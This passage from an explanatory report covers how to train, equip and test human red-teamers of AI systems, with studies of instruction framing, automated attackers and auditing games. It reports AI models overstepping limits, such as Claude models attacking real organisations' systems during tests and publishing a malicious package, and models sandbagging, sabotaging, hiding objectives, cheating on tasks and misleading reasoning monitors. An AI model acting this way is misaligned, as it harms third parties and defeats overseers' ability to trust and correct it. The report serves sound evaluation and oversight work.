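Whether the course helps the developer depends on how the developer uses the trainee's report. If it only fixes the reported flaws, the course helps, because the developer can fix four instead of three. But if it also relies on the trainee's estimate of how many flaws remain, it will think there are three when there are six. Before the course, it would have thought there were six when there were seven, so the course would make it underestimate the remaining risk by much more.

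The extra confidence could also cancel out the gain in skill. If trainees find flaws faster after the course but stop halfway through the time allowed, they might find no more flaws than before. A test that makes everyone use the full time wouldn't show this effect, so at least one exercise should let trainees decide when to stop.

### Measuring the gap and reducing it

Organisers should collect estimates when trainees finish a test, before anyone scores it or discusses the answers. Each trainee estimates the probability that each finding they reported is real, and the share of the serious flaws that they found. Preferably, organisers don't tell trainees how many flaws there are, so that the test resembles a real job. Comparing these estimates with the test results shows whether trainees are too sure of their findings and whether they overestimate how complete their search was.

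When going through the missed flaws, the instructor shows each trainee their estimate beside their score. It also helps to ask why the trainee stopped testing. For example, they may have assumed that an AI agent's email tool was safe after testing only its chat window.

One round of this exercise may not be enough. *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback* describes students in a biology course whose estimates stayed inaccurate even after practice tests showed them how they were doing. Trainees should therefore repeat the exercise on several systems and record every gap. Nebel, in *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*, also recommends having learners recall material from memory, which reduces the false confidence that comes from rereading it.

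Discussion may help beginners if they write down their own estimates first. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, people judged whether scientific findings would hold up when the studies were repeated. Beginners tended to move their estimates in the right direction after talking to their peers. They also became more confident, so an organiser should score estimates made before and after the discussion separately.

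It makes sense to reward accurate estimates, but a small gap between estimated and actual detections should never be the only goal. A trainee who finds one flaw out of ten and estimates one is perfectly calibrated but has missed nine flaws. The organiser should therefore report detection and calibration together, and compare group averages from before and after the course. If graduates find more flaws but their average gap has widened, the course needs more feedback on missed flaws and perhaps harder practice targets.

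A record of how evaluators' past estimates compared with their results can also help people who read their reports. If a team has typically found 40% of the flaws when it estimated 70%, a manager should expect the true figure to be closer to 40% the next time it estimates 70%. This correction is rough and may fail on an unfamiliar kind of system, but it is probably better than accepting the estimate unadjusted.

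Evaluators should state in every report what they did not test. A reader who sees only "We found no serious flaws" may assume that they tested everything. It would be more useful to write, for example, that two people spent three days testing the chatbot in English and did not test other languages, uploaded files or the tool that sends email. Evaluators should draft this list before they write their conclusions, while they still have time to test anything they forgot.

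## Instructing, equipping and supervising briefly trained red-teamers

The people who design an exercise choose its instructions, tools and supervision, and these choices can change what the same evaluators find. When nobody has tested a system's email tool, for example, the reason is often a decision made before the evaluators started. If their instructions mentioned only the chat window, most of them will have tested only that, however skilled they were.

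### What the instructions change

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, from November 2026, reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Their instructions had little in common. One was to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and defined harm in detail. Time limits for people and tools ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

To see whether such differences matter, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises with human participants. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The lowest level named only the kind of harm, the middle named a narrower type, such as loss of life, and the highest added one specific harm. An AI attacker then prepared 100 attacks from each set. The researchers tried every attack on five models,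 and another AI model judged the 20,812 valid attempts.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

All four features made a statistically significant difference. The best level of detail depended on the harm. For harms to autonomy, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harms the most specific instructions did best, at 22.7%.

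The attackers were AI models, so any effect on people is an inference. The effect of examples seems fairly likely to carry over, since a person can copy a pattern as easily as a model can. The effect of definitions seems less likely to, because the researchers suggest that definitions may trigger safety refusals, which are hardly a concern for a person writing attacks in their own words. Definitions also help people decide which outputs to report, a benefit that an attack success rate doesn't measure. A team that dropped definitions to raise its success rate by a few points might just send the developer more false alarms.

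Even for AI attackers, the evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than 20,812 attempts would suggest. The averages imply that only two of the five original documents had examples, so the comparison is between those two and three others that also differed in other ways. The evidence on detail is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied the amount of detail within every document.

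They also compared how much the instructions and the target model affected the odds of success. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. If people respond at all similarly, two teams with different instructions could reach quite different conclusions about the same model. Organisers should therefore keep the instructions with the results, because finding few psychological harms is weak evidence that such harms are rare if nobody asked the evaluators to look for them.

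### When everyone starts from the same examples

A higher success rate may just mean that evaluators keep finding the same flaw. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this could happen. The researchers had an AI attacker write prompts from the point of view of an invented person and tested them on six models. The average success rate rose from 15.3% without an invented person to 25.7% with one particular invented expert behind every prompt, but the prompts repeated slightly more of each other's words. When the system could invent a new expert to suit each prompt, the success rate was 22.3% and the prompts were more varied than at the start.

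The differences in variety were small, and attempts that are worded differently may still expose the same flaw. Still, the result suggests that a good starting point can make attempts more successful but also more alike.

The examples in a course could affect people in the same way. Suppose all of a course's examples involve chatbots that give dangerous advice, and four graduates then test an agent that can also send email. Each reasonably starts with what they know, has some early success and tries variations on it. If each spends eight of their ten hours this way, 32 of the team's 40 hours go on one kind of failure. That leaves at most eight hours for the email tool, and all four testers could miss the same problems with it.

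Familiarity with the developer's methods can narrow a search too. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One said that red-teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults in that training and became less creative. Another's manager told the team to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have fixed any weakness documented online. That instruction may encourage originality, but the assumption behind it is risky, because nobody will notice if an old attack still works.

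A simple precaution is to give each team member different examples. Members could also write down their own ideas before seeing any examples, and set aside time for parts of the system that the examples don't cover. These measures would be easy to test by assigning them to a random half of the teams and comparing how many distinct flaws each half finds.

### What tools add

Deng and colleagues also adapted their system for people to use and tested it with 11 professional AI evaluators. They first attacked a model by hand for about 10 minutes, then spent about 10 minutes with a menu of risks and attack styles, and about 30 minutes with the full tool, which suggested changes and wrote prompts based on characters the participants had invented.

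Several participants valued the suggestions mainly for breaking a repetitive pattern of thought. Five said a suggestion had led them to an idea it didn't contain. Such help could be particularly useful to beginners, who run out of ideas sooner, but the study had no beginners.

Participants who edited the tool's prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who invented more characters had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues conclude that refining a prompt is probably more productive than inventing another character. That may be right, but the correlations could also arise because people tend to keep working on an attack that seems promising and start again when one is failing. With only 11 participants, the first correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.35. The paper also describes a successful attack by a participant it elsewhere counts as having none. Everyone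 used the full tool last and for longest, so the study can't show whether the tool made them more successful.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, based on 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible. Crucible is a free practice site where people try to make AI systems do things like reveal a secret. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on when they wrote programs to make some or all of their attempts, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

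The gap of 22 percentage points is probably not the improvement an organiser would get by giving a program to an average graduate of a short course. Only about 5% of cases involved any automation, and the people who chose it were presumably better programmers or more determined. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so persistence could explain much of the difference. On the other hand, people had most reason to automate on hard challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is.

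Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. As Mulla and colleagues point out, people don't write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes. A greater worry for organisers is that 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. Many may have given up early, since half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, but access to a practice site does not replace teaching.

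The automated attacker in OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, from July 2026, develops its own ideas, whereas the programs on Crucible mostly carried out their users' ideas. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from the prompt injection contest described earlier, replacing the human-written attacks with new ones. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human attackers when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. When it could practise on the target, it did better than the humans, and GPT-Red did better still.

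OpenAI accepts that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. The comparison also covers only one set of scenarios, in each of which people had already set the attacker's goal.

In OpenAI's early experiments, automated attackers that trained against a single model often settled on a narrow range of strategies, while training against many models encouraged them to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This may be another reason for human red-teamers to practise on several systems.

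These results are a problem for short courses, because basic attacks are among the easiest things to teach in a few days and are also what automated tools now do best. A graduate who can only try variations on known attacks adds little to a team that has a good tool. Some practice in attacking is still worthwhile because it helps people understand the tool's results, but a course should leave plenty of time for work the tool can't do alone.

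Ren and colleagues asked 15 red-teamers about automation. Eleven had high hopes for it but didn't rely on the tools they had, which some described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews predate GPT-Red, so opinions may have changed.

### What people still have to do

Someone has to decide what would count as a serious failure. When OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, people gave GPT-Red three goals, including cancelling another customer's order, and it achieved all three. For a clinic's booking agent, someone would have to know that moving an urgent appointment to next month is far worse than being rude to a patient.

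If red-teamers look for the wrong thing, the rest of their work can be almost worthless. One expert in Ren and colleagues' study received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, and the team wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A tool could do this faster, but a person or tool working from that list would be unlikely to report dangerous advice that contained none of the terms.

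People also have to decide what counts as harm. An AI judge can apply a written rule to thousands of outputs, as one did in the study of instructions, but a person must write the rule, check a sample of verdicts and settle borderline cases. These decisions may need a clinician, or a member of the group that a stereotype targets. One of Deng and colleagues' practitioners noticed that most of the AI-written prompts about social groups sounded like outsiders describing those groups.

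However, automated tools are sometimes right when human reviewers are wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty environments used to train its models. In some cases human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A newly trained evaluator who wants to dismiss a warning should therefore write down why and have a second person check the reason.

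Noticing a failure that nobody specified is the hardest task to delegate. An automated attacker with a fixed goal may record only whether it reached that goal, even if something stranger happened on the way. Tools can look for surprises, but a person still has to think of asking them to. Before 2026, Anthropic had never tested how its models would behave in a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. It learned about this gap when its own tests went wrong.

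### When the test itself goes wrong

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it.

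An outside company, Irregular, built the environments for these tests, and Anthropic supplied the instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither noticed it until July, although the earliest incident had happened in January.

According to Anthropic, the two organisations could have caught the problem by checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs during them, or reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. Better attacking skills wouldn't have prevented it, and these checks don't require rare talent. But somebody has to be responsible for them, especially when one organisation builds the test and another writes the instructions, because each can easily assume that the other has checked.

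Anthropic doesn't attribute the incidents to poorly trained staff, so they aren't evidence that brief training leads to such mistakes. But if specialists could overlook an open connection for months, an organiser shouldn't expect someone who has just finished a two-day course to find one.

The instructions made matters worse because they didn't say which systems the model could attack and presented the lack of internet access as a fact. When that turned out to be false, the model had a reason to treat real companies as part of the game. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give the model an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a description of the environment. Telling people "this is only a test copy" is similarly dangerous if it's wrong, but the instruction "stop and call me if you see a real customer's name" would still work.

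The open connection doesn't explain everything the models did. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation, after finding that the models were reckless in pursuing their task and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs.

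Given this correction, supervisors should compare the account of an evaluator, human or model, with an independent record of what the evaluator did. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the incident that most worried the company because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

Anthropic's first review was also incomplete. In July, it examined about 141,000 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI-led search had missed a set of records, and a fourth incident was discovered only after staff began assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. The AI tools could search far more records than people could, but their first result depended on which records the search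 covered.

Anthropic now expects its outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor it with software that can end a test and alert a person. They should also check that each exercise has a solution, because an AI agent that can't complete a task is more likely to try to get around the limits. A newly trained evaluator could do most of these checks from a list. The supervisor has to make sure they happen and be willing to cancel the test if a check fails.

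### Pressure from the organisation

Even capable evaluators may report little if their employer doesn't want to hear about problems. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said red-teaming came late, after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then a serious finding can mean expensive changes and a missed deadline. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red-teamers should let the defending team win. In another, managers ordered a team to stop after it found a way to interfere with a weather system's sensors.

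Many of the people under this pressure had little standing. More than half of the interviewees had been red-teaming for less than a year. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Graduates of short courses will often be in a similar position, and may find flaws but lack the standing to insist that anyone fix them.

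Seventeen interviews, arranged partly through personal contacts, can't establish how common these problems are, but they show that a team can report no flaws because of pressure, rather than because it lacked skill or the system had no flaws. A supervisor can reduce this risk by agreeing before the test that the team will record every finding and that nobody responsible for the release date can remove one.

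Evaluators may also need protection from the material. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. At one, managers gradually moved the work on AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Rotating distressing work would be fairer and probably keep experienced evaluators for longer.

Deng and colleagues' participants found it easier to write harmful prompts in the voice of a fictional character than in their own. One participant who had written in the first person said, "I kept pulling back." Using fictional characters is a simple way to make the work less personal, but the prompts may be less like those of real users.

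### Dividing the work

The arrangement below builds on the earlier suggestion that experienced staff choose the targets while newly trained evaluators do much of the searching. None of the studies tested this arrangement as a whole.

| Who | Main work | When to involve someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Explore assigned parts of the system, keep logs, apply clear rules to outputs | Ask a specialist about doubtful outputs, and stop if the test environment behaves oddly |
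| Specialists | Choose the risks, write definitions and examples, judge borderline cases and severity | Bring in another expert when a case falls outside their field |
| Automated tools | Repeat known attacks, try many variations, sort outputs | Send flagged outputs and a sample of the rest to a person |
| Supervisor | Check the environment, set limits, monitor the test, protect the findings | Stop the test and tell the system's owner if it affects anything real |

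Suppose a team has a week to test the clinic's booking agent. On Monday, a nurse and a security specialist decide which failures would be serious, while the supervisor confirms that the test copy can't reach real patients' records. An automated tool tries known attacks overnight. On Tuesday, four novices start, each given different examples and a different part of the system to test.

One of them notices that the agent has told a caller the time of another patient's appointment, a failure nobody had listed. The nurse judges it serious, and the tool runs variations overnight to measure how often it happens. On Friday, the supervisor checks the draft report against the logs and adds a list of what the team didn't test.

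A small organisation may have to combine some of these roles. The nurse could also supervise, with technical help to check the environment. A novice who keeps finding problems that others miss could search more freely, since a few people in the prompt injection contest found attacks that worked unusually widely. But the supervisor should not be a manager whose bonus depends on releasing the product on time.

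## Testing evaluators before relying on them

Before assigning a novice to the clinic's booking agent, a supervisor can use a test with planted flaws to estimate how likely the novice is to find a serious flaw. Past projects can't provide this estimate because nobody knows how many flaws the novice missed.

Researchers have run several such tests on AI models, usually calling them auditing games. Although the players were researchers or AI systems rather than graduates of short courses, and the games were mostly meant to test auditing methods, they still show what a good test needs.

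### Games with hidden flaws

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit weaknesses in how it was graded and to keep that objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate for teams like these could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The exercise also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

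*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could tell sandbagging models from clean ones. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse on a test than one can, and an AI model that did it could hide a dangerous ability. One group trained two models to sandbag and prepared three clean ones, two of which had odd but harmless habits such as switching languages. A second group of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

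The evaluators classified one of the five models correctly. They thought each of the three clean models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

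*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic with five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two clean. An AI auditor generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits used the results to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The AI auditor alone clearly exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but its overall summary and average scores obscured them.

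The difference between the two games probably comes more from the models than the people. Anthropic's saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, whereas the sandbagging models came from a group that was trying to fool the investigators. An organiser can get almost any detection rate by choosing how well to hide the flaws, so a score of 40% means little alone. Giving the same test to some untrained people and some experienced evaluators makes the score easier to interpret. If the untrained people find 15% of the flaws and the experienced evaluators find 45%, a graduate of the course who finds 40% is doing well. If untrained people also find 40%, the course may have taught very little.

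### Designing the test

The organiser should start with the failures that would matter most in real use. For the booking agent, these might include revealing another patient's appointment, postponing an urgent one, and obeying instructions hidden in an email. The people who wrote the threat model are well placed to choose them, and should include subtle flaws as well as obvious ones.

Which of two evaluators looks better can depend on the flaws used to test them. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator examine the 56 models in AuditBench, each of which has one of 14 planted behaviours. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 30.9% when it could also read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool. The differences were much larger for some individual behaviours. When models withheld information from users who might harm animals,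 the investigator found the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone and 37 with the summaries. For models that agreed with users even when the users were wrong, the figures were 17 and 41. A test containing only one of these behaviours would have given a badly misleading comparison. The same could happen when comparing two human evaluators, so a test needs several flaws of each important kind, with a separate score for each kind.

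The next step is to plant the flaws and check that they work. An organiser who can't retrain a model can alter the software around it, for example by letting the booking agent read records it shouldn't see. Someone who won't take the test should then try to trigger each flaw several times, because planted flaws don't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and far more often than an unmodified model did. If an organiser plants ten flaws, four of which don't work, and an evaluator finds five of the other six, the evaluator would score 50% despite finding 83% of the working flaws.

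Evaluators shouldn't have seen the system before or know which kinds of flaw it contains. In research on code review, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it after a warning that it was there. A hint like this would make evaluators look better at finding flaws than they would be on a real job.

Some of the systems should be clean, meaning they contain no planted flaws and experienced evaluators have found nothing serious in them. Otherwise, an evaluator can score well by reporting everything. Evaluators do seem tempted to do this. When researchers hired 30 web developers to review a small application with seven known vulnerabilities, those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

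False alarms also make an evaluator's silence less informative, as a calculation based on Kaur shows. Suppose an evaluator reports a serious flaw in 90% of flawed systems and 10% of clean ones. If this evaluator reports nothing, the odds that the system is flawed fall by a factor of

(1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.90) = 9

If the evaluator also flagged 85% of clean systems, the factor would be only 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. A test containing only flawed systems would give both evaluators the same score.

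Everyone being tested should have the same amount of time, roughly what they would have on a real project. The team in the sandbagging game had no time to try its best technique on some of the models. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that using it on those models would probably have exposed the second sandbagger and cleared one of the clean models.

Evaluators should also all get the same background material. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks, and scored how clearly the agents cheated from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and agent, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the agent's behaviour on a related benchmark. A short summary of the benchmark, without the records, produced most of the increase. In another pairing, giving the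 auditor real software as inspiration lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3. Background material may affect people less, but if only one group of evaluators gets a page of it, the organiser can't tell whether the page or the training explains their results.

The people who score the reports shouldn't know who wrote them or which evaluators took the course. At least two people should score each report independently, because scorers can disagree even when they use a written scale. Slater and colleagues used three AI judges, which agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The organiser also needs a rule about guessing. AuditBench's investigator could name ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but a developer who received nine wrong guesses with every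 right one would soon stop reading the reports.

Evaluators will sometimes find a real flaw that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their models already had, and they note that this complicates scoring. If scorers can reproduce such a flaw, they shouldn't count it as a false alarm. They should record it separately, because the detection rate is the share of planted flaws that evaluators find.

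Finally, the organiser should repeat the test later on a new system, since one result may be luck. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* describes 400 attempts by AI models to break into the same deliberately vulnerable system. The experiment, published in 2026, found that one model fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and another in 56%. If an organiser had run each model once, the better one would have come out ahead with probability

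0.85 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 37%

and most of the time the result would have been a tie. The less consistent model also had a strength that one run couldn't show. It took a different route in 98 of its 100 runs, so repeated use might reveal more ways into a system.

People can't repeat a test in this way because they remember the answers. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives this as a reason to use AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. In July 2025, its investigator solved the game by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another system combined the findings of many investigators. Before comparing people's scores on an old test and a new one, an organiser could run an AI evaluator many times on both to see whether they are about equally hard. This would be only a rough check, since Anthropic warns that its investigators sometimes struggle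 in ways that people would not.

### How many flaws are enough

An evaluator who finds 8 of 10 planted flaws scores 80%, but ten flaws are too few to measure a detection probability precisely. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time.

| Flaws found | Score | 95% interval for detection probability |
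|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |

An evaluator with the first result could be missing more than half of all such flaws or almost none. Even a test with 50 flaws leaves a range of 24 percentage points for the share missed.

Sometimes an organiser only needs to show that detection is above a minimum, such as 80%. An evaluator whose true rate was exactly 80% would find 14 flaws in a row with probability

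0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

An evaluator with an 80% find rate has a 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.044, chance of making 14 finds without a miss. This is below 5%, so 14 finds without a miss show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 80%. Thirteen would not be enough, since 0.8¹³ is about 0.055. If the organiser wants to allow one miss, the evaluator has to find 21 of 22.

Good evaluators would often fail to meet this standard. Someone with a true detection rate of 90% would pass the 14-flaw test only 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23), so failing it is weak evidence that a person falls short. A lower minimum is much easier to test. Finding five out of five flaws shows that a person's detection rate is above 50%, and an evaluator with a 90% detection rate would do this 59% of the time. That may be a more sensible standard for novices who will work in a team.

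These calculations assume that each flaw is a separate challenge. Fourteen versions of the same flaw are closer to one challenge than to fourteen, since an evaluator who thinks of the right approach will probably find them all. If the flaws come from only two or three families, the true uncertainty is much greater than the table shows.

An evaluator who raises no false alarm on three clean systems could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 63%. To show that the rate is below 10%, the evaluator would need to judge 29 clean systems without a mistake. Most organisations can't prepare that many systems, but they could instead ask for a verdict on each of 29 separate features or sets of recorded conversations.

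Judging a course takes less testing than judging a person. If 20 graduates took a ten-flaw test and their scores varied about as much as those in MITRE's trial, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, the 95% interval for the group's average would extend about 11 points on either side. That is precise enough to distinguish an average of 45% from 30%.

The auditing games are far too small for this kind of calculation. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of investigators aren't enough to estimate a detection rate. Their results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes investigators make than of how often they make them.

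### Evaluators who see different problems

Even experienced people can examine the same thing and report different problems. The best evidence comes from usability testing, in which evaluators look for features of a website or program that confuse users. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyse the same four recorded sessions. Together they identified 93 problems. All four reported only 20% of these, and 46% were each reported by only one evaluator. They agreed more about severe problems, but all four reported only 41% of those.

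More experience doesn't seem to solve this. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), the nine experienced professionals who watched recordings of moderated sessions each reported, on average, 33% of the problems the nine found in total. *The evaluator effect*, a review of 11 studies, describes the same pattern among novices and experienced evaluators. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* puts agreement between evaluators at 5% to 65%, depending on the study and method. In the code-review experiment, none of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate.

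Red-teamers may agree even less, since they don't start from the same recordings. But whether an agent sent a patient's record to a stranger is usually a question of fact, unlike whether a menu is confusing, which is partly a matter of opinion.

A good individual score doesn't guarantee that one evaluator is enough. If an organisation always sends evaluators out in pairs, it should test them in pairs, because individual scores don't show how much their findings overlap.

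### Estimating what everyone missed

The overlap between evaluators' findings can also be used to estimate how many flaws a real system has, when the true number is unknown. Biologists have long estimated animal populations this way, using a method called capture–recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. In software, the first team's findings serve as the marked animals and the second team's findings as the second catch.

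Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the booking agent and a second team, working separately, finds 15. Ten flaws are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of the flaws that exist. Its 15 flaws would then be about half of the total:

total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so the estimate is that 5 remain.

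The estimate is sensitive to how many flaws both teams found. If both had found 8 of the same flaws, the estimate would be about 10 unfound flaws, and if they had found 12, it would be 2. Someone has to decide whether "reveals appointment times" and "leaks patient data" are one flaw or two, and a few such decisions could change the estimate fivefold. If the teams found none of the same flaws, the formula gives no estimate because it would require dividing by zero.

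The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that one team's success with a flaw doesn't make the other's more likely. A shared course can easily break these assumptions. Suppose the booking agent has 50 flaws, and both teams took a course that covers 30 of them. The first team finds 20 of those 30, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the overlap expected by chance. Neither team finds any of the 20 flaws that the course left out. The figures are the same as before, so the estimate is still 5 unfound flaws, but the true number is 25. The estimated total of 30 includes only the flaws the course prepared people to find.

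The estimate is still too low if the teams occasionally find flaws the course didn't cover. If each team had a 10% chance of finding each of the other 20 flaws, the estimated total would rise to about 37, well short of 50. If the teams divide the work, with one testing the chat window and the other the email tool, the estimate will be much too high, because they will find few flaws in common however thorough they are.

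*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared estimates from several versions of capture-recapture with the known number of defects in real software documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions.

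For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be easier to find than others. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most evaluations reached the same recommendation, but that the field lacked experience of using the method in practice. In its simplest form, with *k* inspectors:

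total = different flaws found + (*k* − 1)/*k* × flaws that only one inspector found

In the 1998 usability study, the four evaluators found 93 problems, about 43 of which were each found by only one person. The formula gives an estimated total of 93 + 3/4 × 43 ≈ 125 problems, so all four evaluators missed about 32. False alarms can inflate this estimate because they are less likely than real problems to be reported by several people. If 20 of the 43 were not real problems, the estimate of missed problems would fall to about 17. Scorers should therefore remove false findings before calculating the estimate.

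Recruiting the second team from people who learned the work elsewhere would help more than using a more complicated formula, which can't reveal flaws that nobody in the group would ever find. An organiser could also plant several flaws of a kind the course didn't cover in a copy of the system. If both teams miss all of them, the estimate based on the overlap in their findings is probably too low. When all the evaluators have taken the same course, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

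### Are planted flaws like real ones?

Planted flaws may be a poor substitute for flaws that arise by accident. This is an old concern in software engineering, where Briand and colleagues cite an argument that planted defects are much easier to find. It also applies to AI. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways and found that the method greatly affected how often the investigator succeeded. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. They also note that such narrow training may leave traces that make a model easier to audit than one whose faults developed more diffusely.

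An organiser who uses planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain will get too low a number if the real flaws are harder to find. Suppose evaluators find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there are 12 / 0.8 = 15 real flaws, and 3 remain. If the evaluators have only a 40% chance of finding each real flaw, there are 12 / 0.4 = 30, and 18 remain.

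Planted flaws can also be too hard to find, as they may have been in the sandbagging game, where one group set out to fool the other. Whoever plants the flaws can include only the kinds they think of. If whoever wrote the test took the same course as the evaluators, the test may have the same gaps as their training, and good scores would then be falsely reassuring.

One way to reduce these problems is to use flaws that people later found in real systems. Briand and colleagues did this with two specifications for NASA satellite software, which professionals at NASA inspected. The list of defects came from later stages of development. The study also used two teaching documents, one about a cash machine with 29 defects and one about a parking garage with 27, all of which the writers had made by accident.

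An AI developer could do something similar by keeping a version of a system that had a serious flaw no one noticed at first. Evaluators who don't know about the flaw could then test that version under the usual time limit. The developer would have to keep the surrounding software as well as the model, since many failures depend on both. It should also avoid publicized flaws, because some evaluators will have read about them.

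Flaws from real systems have their own bias, because the ones people have found are probably easier to find, on average, than those nobody has found yet. Known flaws also become outdated as models change, and there may be only a handful each year, too few to measure an evaluator's skill precisely.

It therefore makes sense to use both kinds, with planted flaws to supply enough cases and real ones to check whether the planted ones are hard enough. If a group of evaluators finds 70% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones, the organiser should make the planted flaws harder and use the lower figure in the meantime. A clinic could start now by saving a copy of its booking agent whenever a patient or member of staff reports a serious failure. After a year or two, it would have the beginnings of a test that course designers could not have written in advance.

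## Judging certificates and evaluator qualifications

A clinic that wants someone to test its booking agent may lack the time or skill to assess candidates itself by planting flaws for them to find. It may look for a certificate instead, and so rely on someone else's judgement. The value of that judgement depends mostly on what the holder had to do to earn the certificate.

### What a certificate can show

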